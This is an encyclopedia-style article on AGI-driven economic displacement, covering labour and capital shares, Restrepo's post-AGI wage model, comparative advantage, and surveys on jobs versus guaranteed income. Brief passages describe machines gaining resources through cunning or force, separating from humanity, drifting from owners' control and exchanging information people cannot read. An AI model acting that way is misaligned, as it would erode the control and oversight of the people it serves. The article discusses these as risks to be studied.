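# Human displacement from economic roles and the value of human control over resources

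## Economic roles, ownership and control

Economic displacement means that an economy no longer needs people as workers, managers or entrepreneurs, whatever income they still receive. Economists and AI researchers discuss it mainly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Combined with robots, AGI could bring about full automation, in which machines can do every productive task at least as well as people. No country has reached full automation, and economists disagree about whether any will.

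Displacement from economic roles need not make people poor. If machines did all the work, they would still produce goods, and their owners would collect the income. If the owners were people, humanity as a whole could be much richer than it is now, with no jobs to do. How good or bad that would be depends on what people now get from their economic roles and how much of it they could get from ownership alone.

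### The roles people play

Most adults hold several roles at once. A nurse with a pension is a worker, a consumer, a voter and, through the pension fund, an owner.

Workers sell time and skill for a wage, which is the main income for most households. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said at Yale in November 2026 that middle-class households rely primarily on wages and salaries, while wealthy households get most of their income from capital. Work also brings bargaining power. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden: "Tighter job markets give workers options." Workers can threaten to leave, but this worries an employer only if a replacement is hard to find. A machine that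 does the same job for less removes that worry, even if the employer never dismisses anyone. Strikes also depend on workers being hard to replace, at a larger scale. Work gives people standing too, because others rely on what a bus driver or a surgeon does and usually know it. Workers even have a little influence over what their employer makes, because they can object, refuse or quit.

Managers and entrepreneurs have a lot of that influence. They choose which drug to develop, which shop to close and whom to hire, and together they make most of the daily decisions that direct a market economy. Losing this role would therefore be a different kind of loss from losing a wage. If machines did both the management and the labour, no person other than the owner would be involved in production unless someone deliberately included one.

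Owners receive rent, interest, dividends and capital gains. They can sell what they own, and shareholders can vote on how a company runs. Owning requires no skill and hardly any activity, so this role could outlast the others. But ownership is very unequal. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports that Barr, in the same Yale speech, said the richest tenth of US households hold nearly three-fourths of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold 2%.

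Consumers influence production by spending, because firms make what sells. A consumer's influence is proportional to the money they have to spend, so this role depends on income from the other roles.

Voters choose the governments that tax, regulate and redistribute. This is the only role on the list in which everyone formally counts the same, and it may depend on the labour market more than it appears to. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that a labour market spreads income widely by giving most adults something valuable to sell. They believe that if labour stopped being scarce, societies would struggle with social organization, the distribution of income and the stability of democracy. They offer this as a judgement, and no fully automated democracy exists to test it against.

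Full automation would end the roles of worker, manager and entrepreneur almost by definition. These roles could remain where customers value a good or service partly because a person provides it, as with a live concert. Owners, consumers and voters would still exist formally.

### Labour, capital and their shares

Labour is the productive work that people do, such as a baker's morning shift. Capital is the stock of assets that help to produce other things and that somebody can own, such as the baker's oven, shop or accounting software. If an AI system took over the morning shift, economists would count it as capital, because it has an owner who collects what it earns. So when a machine replaces a worker, the income moves from labour to capital.

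The labour share is the fraction of total income paid to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100,000 left after buying ingredients, pays $60,000 of it in wages and leaves $40,000 to its owner, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%.

The labour share for the whole United States depends on what statisticians include. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it was 66.2% in late 1960. A broader measure, wages and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income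 of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). AI cannot explain all of the decline. Barr dated its start to 2001, two decades before people used chatbots at work. He blamed technology, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power, and acknowledged that part of the fall is due to how the share is measured.

What happens to the shares as machines pile up depends on how well machines can stand in for people. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if accumulating capital raises the capital share, and gross complements if it lowers it. In the standard textbook formula,

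capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, c a constant, and σ the "elasticity of substitution", a measure of how easily production can switch from one to the other. A σ above 1 makes them gross substitutes, and a σ below 1 makes them gross complements. Take an economy that earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and then double the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same:

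| | Before | Machines double, gross complements (σ = 0.5) | Machines double, gross substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 125 | 136 |
| Wages | 60 | 94 | 70 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 31 | 66 |
| Capital share | 40% | 25% | 49% |

When machines and workers are gross complements, workers are the bottleneck. A second oven is not worth much without a second baker, so owners bid for bakers, and total wages rise by more than the whole increase in output. When they are gross substitutes, the new ovens can partly replace bakers, and the owners keep most of the increase. Wages rise in both columns, so the labour share can fall while pay rises. However, if σ stays above 1 and machines keep accumulating, the capital share rises towards 100%.

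### Title and effective control

Title is the legal right to an asset and its income. Effective control is the ability to decide what the asset is used for. Different people often hold title and control. A ten-year-old who inherits a farm has title to it, while a guardian decides what to plant. Someone who hires a car for a week decides where it goes but has no title to it. A saver with an index fund is entitled to the returns on small shares in hundreds of companies, but has almost no say in what they build.

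This arrangement works tolerably well for savers, partly because fund managers, directors, journalists and employees can notice when a company goes wrong, and some of them can do something about it. Full automation would leave fewer people in a position to notice or act. To direct an automated company, an owner would need to understand what it was doing, judge the alternatives and have instructions that took effect, and might depend on machines at every step. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that within a decade firms may deploy AI agents that plan and carry out long, complex tasks with little direct human oversight. The gap between legal ownership and effective control could then widen through ordinary, lawful delegation.

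### The central scenario and its four questions

In the central scenario, machines do all the work and people own them. Income reaches people as dividends, fund payouts or transfers from a state that owns or taxes the machines.

The central scenario goes much further than the automation of recent decades, which mostly removed tasks but not whole occupations. Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that both lost routine tasks to computers over about forty years. Accounting clerks lost the simpler part of their work, and their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part, and their wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. In both jobs, employers still paid people to do the remaining work. In the central scenario, no such work remains, but people are generously assumed to own everything that replaced them. This raises four questions.

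People who lose their economic roles might not remain owners. Property rights have value only while courts, police and legislatures uphold them, and people who no longer work or manage have fewer ways to influence those institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, bases its warning on ownership's dependence on these institutions.

Owning the machines might not give people control over them. People could keep all their shares and dividends while the machines gradually came to operate in ways the owners would not have chosen.

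Humanity as a group could own the machines while most individuals owned almost nothing, an outcome that Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel take seriously in their 2025 essay on capital and inequality. Suppose that all US income went to owners in proportion to the wealth they hold today, with no taxes or transfers. By a rough calculation from Barr's wealth figures, the bottom half of households would get 2% of it, so their average income would be one twenty-fifth of the overall average. Average household income would have to grow twenty-fivefold before the bottom half averaged what the mean household gets now. At past rates that would take many generations, but it might take far less time in an economy whose machines can build more machines. Whether the bottom half's share would be large enough therefore depends on total income as well. Some goods complicate this further, because their value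 depends on having more than others do.

If ownership is secure, the owners really do decide, and everyone has plenty, would anything still be missing? People might miss being needed, or mind that human effort made no difference to how things turned out. Someone who thinks work provides only income will answer no and can concentrate on the other three questions.

People could lose their economic roles, ownership or control of resources without losing all three. A country might protect property rights perfectly for a century yet lose control of the property in the first decade. A rich minority might keep firm control while most people had neither property nor income. So an argument that property rights would survive AGI does little to reassure someone who worries about losing control or no longer being needed.

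### A short history of the question

Economists have usually treated people as consumers with preferences and machines as things that people invest in. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, instead modeled both as entities that absorb resources and supply services. His slides for *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) list ownership among the topics ("AIAs" are artificially intelligent agents). Later that year, in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) distinguished two ways machines could come to command resources. They could do so within the system of property rights, for instance by saving more patiently than people, or outside it, through superior cunning or force.

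Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes for a general audience two scenarios that Korinek developed with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. Ordinary people lose out in both. In one, the richest people use technology to enhance themselves until they effectively become another species. In the other, autonomous machines separate themselves from humanity altogether. At that time this was a minority concern. In the introduction to *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview about Korinek's paper with Megan Juelfs on a possible end of human work, Pethokoukis (2022) reminded readers that machines had never taken all the jobs.

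As AI systems improved between 2024 and 2026, the discussion spread beyond a few theorists and shifted from jobs towards power. The Kulveit piece, the Trammell and Patel piece, and Hadfield and Koh's survey all date from this period. By 2026 central bankers had joined the discussion. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, weighed broad gains against wider gaps in income and wealth. In November Sperling argued that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to make up for lost jobs, and should use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. This proposal treats the worker's role as worth keeping for more than the wage, but it assumes that people would still have useful work to do, which the central scenario denies.

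### Displacement in late 2026

The US labour market is far from the central scenario, though AI may already be hurting one group of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use payroll records through June 2026 and find no economy-wide displacement. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. The researchers stress that these patterns are descriptive and that the gap shrinks once they account for education.

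Newer evidence is mixed. Irwin and Brown report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, but high interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring are rival explanations to AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. For France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, find that permanent hiring of young people is falling faster in occupations exposed to AI, but they find no clear difference in total staff between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. The Canadian figures are the hardest to reconcile with AI as the cause. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the youth hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure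 to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to it. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that US unemployment was 4% in November 2026 and that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000.

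## What human labour is worth when machines can do all of it

Worries about work under full automation usually concern one of three outcomes: lower wages, a smaller labour share, or an end to working. Any of them can come without the others. An identity links wages to the labour share:

average wage = labour share × output per worker.

So wages can rise while the labour share falls, as in the earlier example of an economy that doubles its machines. This has already happened in the United States, where the labour share has declined, yet the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation (Smith, 2024, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*).

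Autor and Kausik (2026) go further in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They estimate that the falling labour share itself produced about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because shifting tasks to machines raised output enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. I would not rely on this number. In their equation, the effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes if capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, so the estimate partly reflects a choice of units. They also assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall along with the labour share where the cause is firms gaining market power.

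In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages and lowers the labour share as long as the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI lies between 1 and 1/α, where α is capital's weight in production. If α is 1/3, a common value, the upper limit is 3, and wages fall only above it. According to the paper, existing estimates of the elasticity are below the upper limit. But those estimates come from economies whose machines cannot do everything, and the elasticity under full automation could be much higher.

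Wages can also fall while the labour share stays the same. If a farming country's output is L^0.6 × W^0.4, where L is the number of workers and W the amount of land, workers in a competitive market always receive 60% of output. But if the number of workers doubles and the amount of land does not change, the average wage falls by 24%.

Whether people work depends on what else they live on. Someone with $200,000 a year in dividends may turn down a job at $40 an hour that a neighbour with no savings would take at $4. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, while living standards rise sharply, because people also earn income from investments. (Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour.) Living standards can rise while wages collapse only for people who have investments or receive transfers.

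### Restrepo's model

The most complete account of wages after AGI comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers, at a cost. The amount of any one kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human work that goes into it, Q is the compute (computing power) that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no amount of compute will do. Restrepo defines AGI as the point where α is finite for every kind of work. Machines can then do everything, though it may not be worth having them do it. For physical work, Q includes the energy that runs the robots. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

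Restrepo treats the human touch in the same way. A therapist's empathy may be hard to copy, but he assumes that enough compute can make up for any deficit. His example is an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. In his view, human therapists merely have a high α. Much of the disagreement described below is about whether he is right.

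He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without limit, either the amount of that work must also grow without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays modest. He suggests the arts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

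Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, meaning the tasks that are essential. If only people did one of these tasks, its price would rise as everything else expanded, until it exceeded the finite cost of doing the task with compute and someone automated it. The price of supplementary work isn't pushed up in this way, so some of it may still be done only by people.

Once machines do every bottleneck task, an hour of human work is worth the compute that it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

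Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

A is the output from one more unit of compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s), their "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to match one of them at the task they can do that takes the most compute. Before AGI, people and compute multiply each other, so more compute makes each worker more productive. The plus sign means that after AGI they add instead, so more compute does not raise what a worker contributes. The wage settles at A × CEU(s).

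In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers and two essential tasks, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each task done. Before AGI, 50 people do each task, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.5. After AGI, machines can do a unit of the first task with 1 unit of compute and a unit of the second with 4. All the workers move to the second task, where they save the most compute, and once the supply of compute, Q, reaches 400 units, output is (Q + 400)/4.

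| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 17% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Wages double and then stay constant while output keeps growing with compute, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to about 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains together perform roughly 10^28. The 10^54 estimate is very speculative, but labour's share would be under 1% even if computers reached only 10^30.

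Supplementary work does not stop the labour share from falling. People who do it must earn less than A × CEU(s), because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate the work. People continue to do it because many are available at low wages.

Restrepo also argues that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they did before. If their wages outside the zone were lower than that, the move would raise total output, which cannot happen if markets already arrange production efficiently. So wages outside must be at least as high. The argument applies to the sum of all wages, not to the wages of a particular radiologist or driver. It also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs, since otherwise the people in the zone would have to compete with machines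 for land and energy.

The path to this end point could be rough. If compute limits automation, total wages rise steadily, though wages for particular skills dip temporarily. If algorithms are the limit, firms can automate a task as soon as a method works. Workers then earn a scarcity premium while nobody can automate their last task, and lose it abruptly when someone does.

Critics can accept the reasoning but reject its starting assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that machines never master one essential kind of physical work. If physical work has the exponent β in a Cobb-Douglas production function (the type used for the farming country above), labour's share of income settles at β, however much compute the economy acquires. With β at 0.2, workers would collect a fifth of a growing total for ever. But this assumes that full automation never arrives. *Automation,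 Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the transition to full automation, when fewer tasks need people but the people still doing them become more productive. Labour income during the transition depends on the balance between these two effects.

### Comparative advantage and copying

A much older argument is that people will have work even if machines are better at all of it. Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that he gives up less by typing than the investor would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something. Smith therefore thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will keep well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

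The example works because the investor cannot be copied. Suppose he makes $1,000 an hour from deals and types twice as fast as the secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing saves him half an hour, so he would pay up to $500 for it. Now suppose he can run copies of himself for $10 an hour. A copy does the same typing in half an hour, for $5, so the most he would pay the secretary for an hour's work drops to $5. Typing is still the secretary's comparative advantage, but it no longer earns enough to live on.

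Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that the theory shows both sides gain from trade but not how they split the gains, and that the floor under wages falls as compute gets cheaper. Restrepo adds that people often misremember David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the idea. In Ricardo's example, at least one of two countries specializes. When one country is far bigger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and here the machines are the bigger country.

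Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, notes that two well-supported economic principles give opposite predictions about the price of AGI. When the number of workers grows, they find new things to do and labour keeps its value, which suggests that AGI will stay expensive. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it at falling cost, which suggests that AGI will become cheap. Because AGI is both labour and a manufactured product, its price at any moment depends on whether new uses or new factories are growing faster, and Byrnes thinks a race between them implies explosive growth. He guesses that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run, in which case people competing with it could not earn enough to eat.

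A wage of ten cents an hour need not mean starvation, because goods also get cheaper if machines make everything for ten cents an hour. In Restrepo's model, what the wage buys stays at A × CEU(s) however little compute costs in dollars. Wages collapse in terms of goods only if something besides compute and labour limits production.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, treats AGI as a vast increase in the supply of labour. If labour, capital and land all matter to production and land cannot grow, then expanding labour and capital together lowers what each extra worker adds to output, and so lowers wages. The effect is fairly modest. If land's exponent in the production function is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital halves the wage, and doubling productivity would restore it. Barnett accepts that innovation could keep wages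 up for many years, but he is pessimistic about the long run because productivity cannot improve for ever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

When innovation runs out, the number of machine workers can keep growing until the wage barely covers the cost of running one more. Hunger used to set this wage floor for human workers. A machine may need much less energy than a person to do the same work, so the floor could fall below what a person needs to live. Barnett estimates, while acknowledging that he is guessing, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

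Restrepo agrees that his guarantee about wages would fail if land were scarce, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would not fall. That is reassuring for people who own land, but a tenant with only labour to sell could still end up worse off.

None of these models includes the cost of dealing with workers. Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that people can only adapt so far, that they would use valuable inputs less efficiently than machines, and that hiring them has transaction costs. Suppose a person's work saves a firm $15 an hour in compute, but supervising them, insuring them and slowing the process down to fit them costs $20. The firm will not hire that person at any wage. So people could be out of work even though the formula gives them a positive wage.

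In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell discussed why these costs might grow. Future production lines could run thousands of times faster than human thought, with AI systems exchanging information in a form that people cannot read. Trammell drew on a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb. At present, a firm may refuse to automate nine tenths of a job if the machine does it slightly worse and spoils the finished product. Later, firms could keep people out of production for the same reason, because one slow or careless human step could spoil the machines' work.

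### Paying for people as such

The strongest case for human work is that people sometimes want a person to do it for reasons other than cost. Many people would rather watch a person play chess than watch a stronger computer, and Trammell expects the same of football. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sorrow as well as recognize it. Some people also think, on moral grounds, that only a person should sentence another person to prison, even if a machine would do so more fairly.

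Tastes can change, however, and a large enough improvement in quality could outweigh most people's preference for a human. A patient who prefers a human doctor today may reconsider once a machine is much better at finding tumours. The moral reasons seem stronger when they don't depend on results. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges explain themselves better loses that reason once machines do it better. In the interview Trammell went further and called the habit of reserving judging, legislating and licensed professions for people transitional, because political systems run by AI might eventually outcompete the others.

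Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks such preferences could support a large part of the economy (*What will be scarce?*, 2026). He calls this part the relational sector, meaning the goods and services whose value comes partly from the person who provides them. Trammell calls these "human-intrinsic" goods. Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the rest of their growing incomes on other things. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changing prices. If richer people want more human attention, spending on it should grow as incomes rise.

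Imas also ran experiments with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. (In the interview, Imas said that being the only copy made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger claim than his written figure supports.) People seem to see AI work as copyable whatever the seller promises. But buyers have always cared who made a picture, so a preference for human work is easy to find in art, and these bids are weak evidence of what patients would pay to keep a human nurse.

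Imas's conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He allows that the labour share may fall, but claims that it will not reach zero and that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

Trammell has shown how little it takes to get a much stronger result. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines a consumer whose well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

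where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. This person does not care much for human services. Machines alone can provide up to 10 units of well-being and people at most 1. But both terms flatten out, and machines can multiply K without limit while the supply of L is fixed.

To find labour's share of spending, take the worth of one more unit of each good, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Prices must be proportional to these values, or consumers would switch from one good to the other. Spending is price times quantity. With L = 1:

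| Machine-made goods (K) | Worth of one more machine-made unit | Worth of one more human unit | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

At K = 10, consumers spend almost all their money on each other's services because everything else has become almost free, but those services supply only about 6% of their well-being.

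Trammell argues that standard growth models hide this possibility because they lump all goods into a single "output". In these models, labour keeps a high share of income only if people are also needed to build the machines. But in his example, labour's share rises if machines can build machines without help, because K grows faster. The standard models also usually assume that people divide their budgets in the same way at every income. In his example, with K at 5 and L at 1 per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on them.

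### Why the labour share could fall anyway

Trammell does not believe that this example describes the future. Labour is only one of many things that could stay scarce. Beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, cleared flight paths and patented products could too, and any of them might absorb the spending that goes to people in the example. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and that sector's wages come to less than 0.6% of GDP. From that starting point, it is hard to see why spending should shift towards singers rather than copper. Contest goods such as weapons and advertising could also take a growing share of spending.

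New machine-made goods also keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on songs compared with everything else, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell gives a similar example about Coca-Cola. Rivals kept inventing other drinks, so the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though the company could limit its supply as it liked.

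US data fit this account. Trammell cites Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and that capital goods have been getting cheaper. Both trends should have raised the labour share, but it fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital. Computing shows the tension between glut and invention. Patel pointed out in the interview that the number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold while the share of spending on computing has fallen. Yet by mid-2026 an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent than three years earlier, because better models had made the same chip more useful.

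Imas replies that doctors, teachers and carers are a better comparison than concerts. He describes a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have done the tests and paperwork, and notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in a comment on the essay that the rich can only choose from goods that exist today, so their choices are little evidence of what people will buy once machines have invented new ones.

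Trammell has the stronger argument about the labour share. Most of the 50 million do work that no machine can yet do well, so their number does not measure how many customers would insist on a person if they had a real choice. Imas does not claim otherwise. He wants researchers to ask customers how much extra they would pay, for each task, to have a person do it, and says that nobody has collected such data at scale.

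Trammell's last reason is time. A concert takes an evening, and the better the alternatives are, the more that evening costs. This can make people turn down human services even when they are free, just as most people would refuse a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse. He changes the consumer's well-being to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L,

where L is now the fraction of time spent on human services and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^−K), and an hour with people is worth 1. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, this consumer spends no time at all on human services. If N is 2, that happens when K passes about 0.69, and if N is 10, when K passes about 0.11. If N is 1 or less, it never happens.

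The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the thousandth hour with other people is worth as much as the first. If the last term were √L instead of L, early hours would be worth more than later ones, and people would always spend some of their time on human services. They would spend about 6% of it that way if an hour with machines was worth 2, and 0.25% if it was worth 10.

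## How people react to the prospect of losing their economic role

Nobody has lived under full automation, so researchers can only ask people to imagine it, and the answers depend heavily on the scenario. In one large survey, three quarters of workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. In another, about half of respondents wanted a future society to guarantee jobs, while two fifths wanted it to guarantee incomes. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first survey asked about a personal choice and the second about what society should guarantee.

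### Leaving a job for a guaranteed income

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India to find out what people would want in return for their jobs. The polling organization More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works.

The 7,106 respondents who had a job received a series of offers of a guaranteed income, with their existing health care, pension and paid leave, if they quit. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose by ten percentage points at a time to 120%. A slight majority would have quit by the time the offer reached 80%, about 65% by 90% and about 75% by 100%. One in five refused even 120%. In India 29% refused, compared with 16% to 18% in the other countries, but all the Indian respondents were online and 77% of them had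 a university degree.

Jacobs models the choice with a formula. The income that would just persuade someone to leave is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α,

where M is the salary, N_W is what the job gives besides pay (purpose, company, status), N_NW is what life without the job gives besides money, and α is the value of an extra unit of income. Someone who cares only about pay has T* = M. Jacobs concentrates on the extra that some groups want compared with others. But if the calculation includes everybody, even those who refused every offer, the median worker would leave for 80% of salary, which makes the last term negative. On $60,000, roughly the median full-time salary in the United States, the median worker would give up $12,000 a year to be free of the job.

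That may overstate how much people dislike working. A salary stops if the employer goes bust, but the offered income never stops, so some people may have accepted less in exchange for security. Workers who thought AI more likely to replace them accepted two to four percentage points less for each standard deviation of perceived threat, though Jacobs warns that pessimists might both expect to be replaced and ask for less. Starting the offers at 60% may also make 70% sound generous, and anyone who would have left for 40% is recorded as accepting 60%.

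Jacobs then sorted 6,224 workers by the aspect of work that they rated most important:

| Most important aspect of work | Share of workers | Median offer accepted, leaving out those who refused all | Refused even 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 80% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
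| Community | 23% | 70% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 60% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

Most people in every group would leave. Workers who care most about purpose refuse most often. But after adjusting for age, income, occupation and other factors, they ask for only about two percentage points more than workers who care most about pay. The gap is about six points if the estimate accounts for people who refused every offer. Jacobs's full model explains about 5% of the variation in the offers people accepted, so a person's reason for working is a poor predictor of the price at which they would stop.

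The finding that three quarters of workers care most about something other than pay also depends partly on how Jacobs handled ties. Of the 6,224 workers, 2,000 gave the same top score to two or three aspects. Jacobs grouped them under whichever of those aspects fewer people rate that highly, which was usually not pay.

Some workers may have refused because they expect to be promoted, and an income tied to their current salary would leave out later raises. If this were the main reason, young workers should ask for the most. Among those who accepted an offer, however, workers under 30 asked for the least, 73% of salary on average, and those aged 55 and over asked for the most, 78%.

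The 75% who would quit for their full salary would be leaving one job while the rest of the labour market stayed the same, so the figure does not estimate how many people would be content with no economic role. The last two columns of the table show answers to a separate question about how people would spend their time if they were redundant and had a basic income. Weighted by group size, about 46% would look for paid work or start a business. Workers who care most about status would quit for the least money, and Jacobs suggests that many of them would use the income to seek status in other work. Full automation would remove that other work too.

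### Jobs or incomes for everyone

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a poll of 1,041 people in 64 countries, run with another nonprofit, the Windfall Trust. Respondents chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks, a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and a "Guaranteed Income Society". Of the respondents, 52% chose jobs and 39% chose income. The remaining 9% had no preference, according to Perrigo's (2026) April article for TIME, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*.

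The sample averaged about 16 people per country. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and does not present them as representative of any country. Two thirds were under 35. A gap of 13 points is too wide to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but people who take paid online studies may differ from other people in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America.

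Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found a much wider gap. The firm asked 6,594 Americans in March 2026 how the government should protect people from job losses that AI causes. Of those polled, 54% wanted it to create jobs, 17% wanted direct income support, 15% wanted neither and 14% were not sure.

In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 US adults about a future in which robots and computers can do many human jobs. Of the respondents, 60% favoured a guaranteed income and 58% favoured a federal programme that would pay people to do tasks. Pew asked about the two policies separately, so respondents could support both.

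The options were far from identical:

| Survey | What the jobs option promised | What the income option promised | For jobs | For income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | Shorter hours and better conditions | A society where work is no longer central | 52% | 39% |
| Blue Rose Research | New "good-paying jobs" for workers who lose theirs to AI | Money to meet basic needs | 54% | 17% |
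| Pew Research Center | Pay for tasks, even if machines do them faster and more cheaply | An income that meets basic needs | 58% | 60% |

Both of the 2026 questions make the jobs attractive. Blue Rose asks people to choose between good pay and basic needs, so someone who cared only about money would choose the good pay. Pew's question is the most useful for judging whether people value work itself, because it offers them jobs that machines could do better, and 58% still supported the policy. But at least 18% of Pew's respondents must have supported both policies, since 60% and 58% add up to 118%. A question that made these people choose would record which policy they preferred, but not that they supported both.

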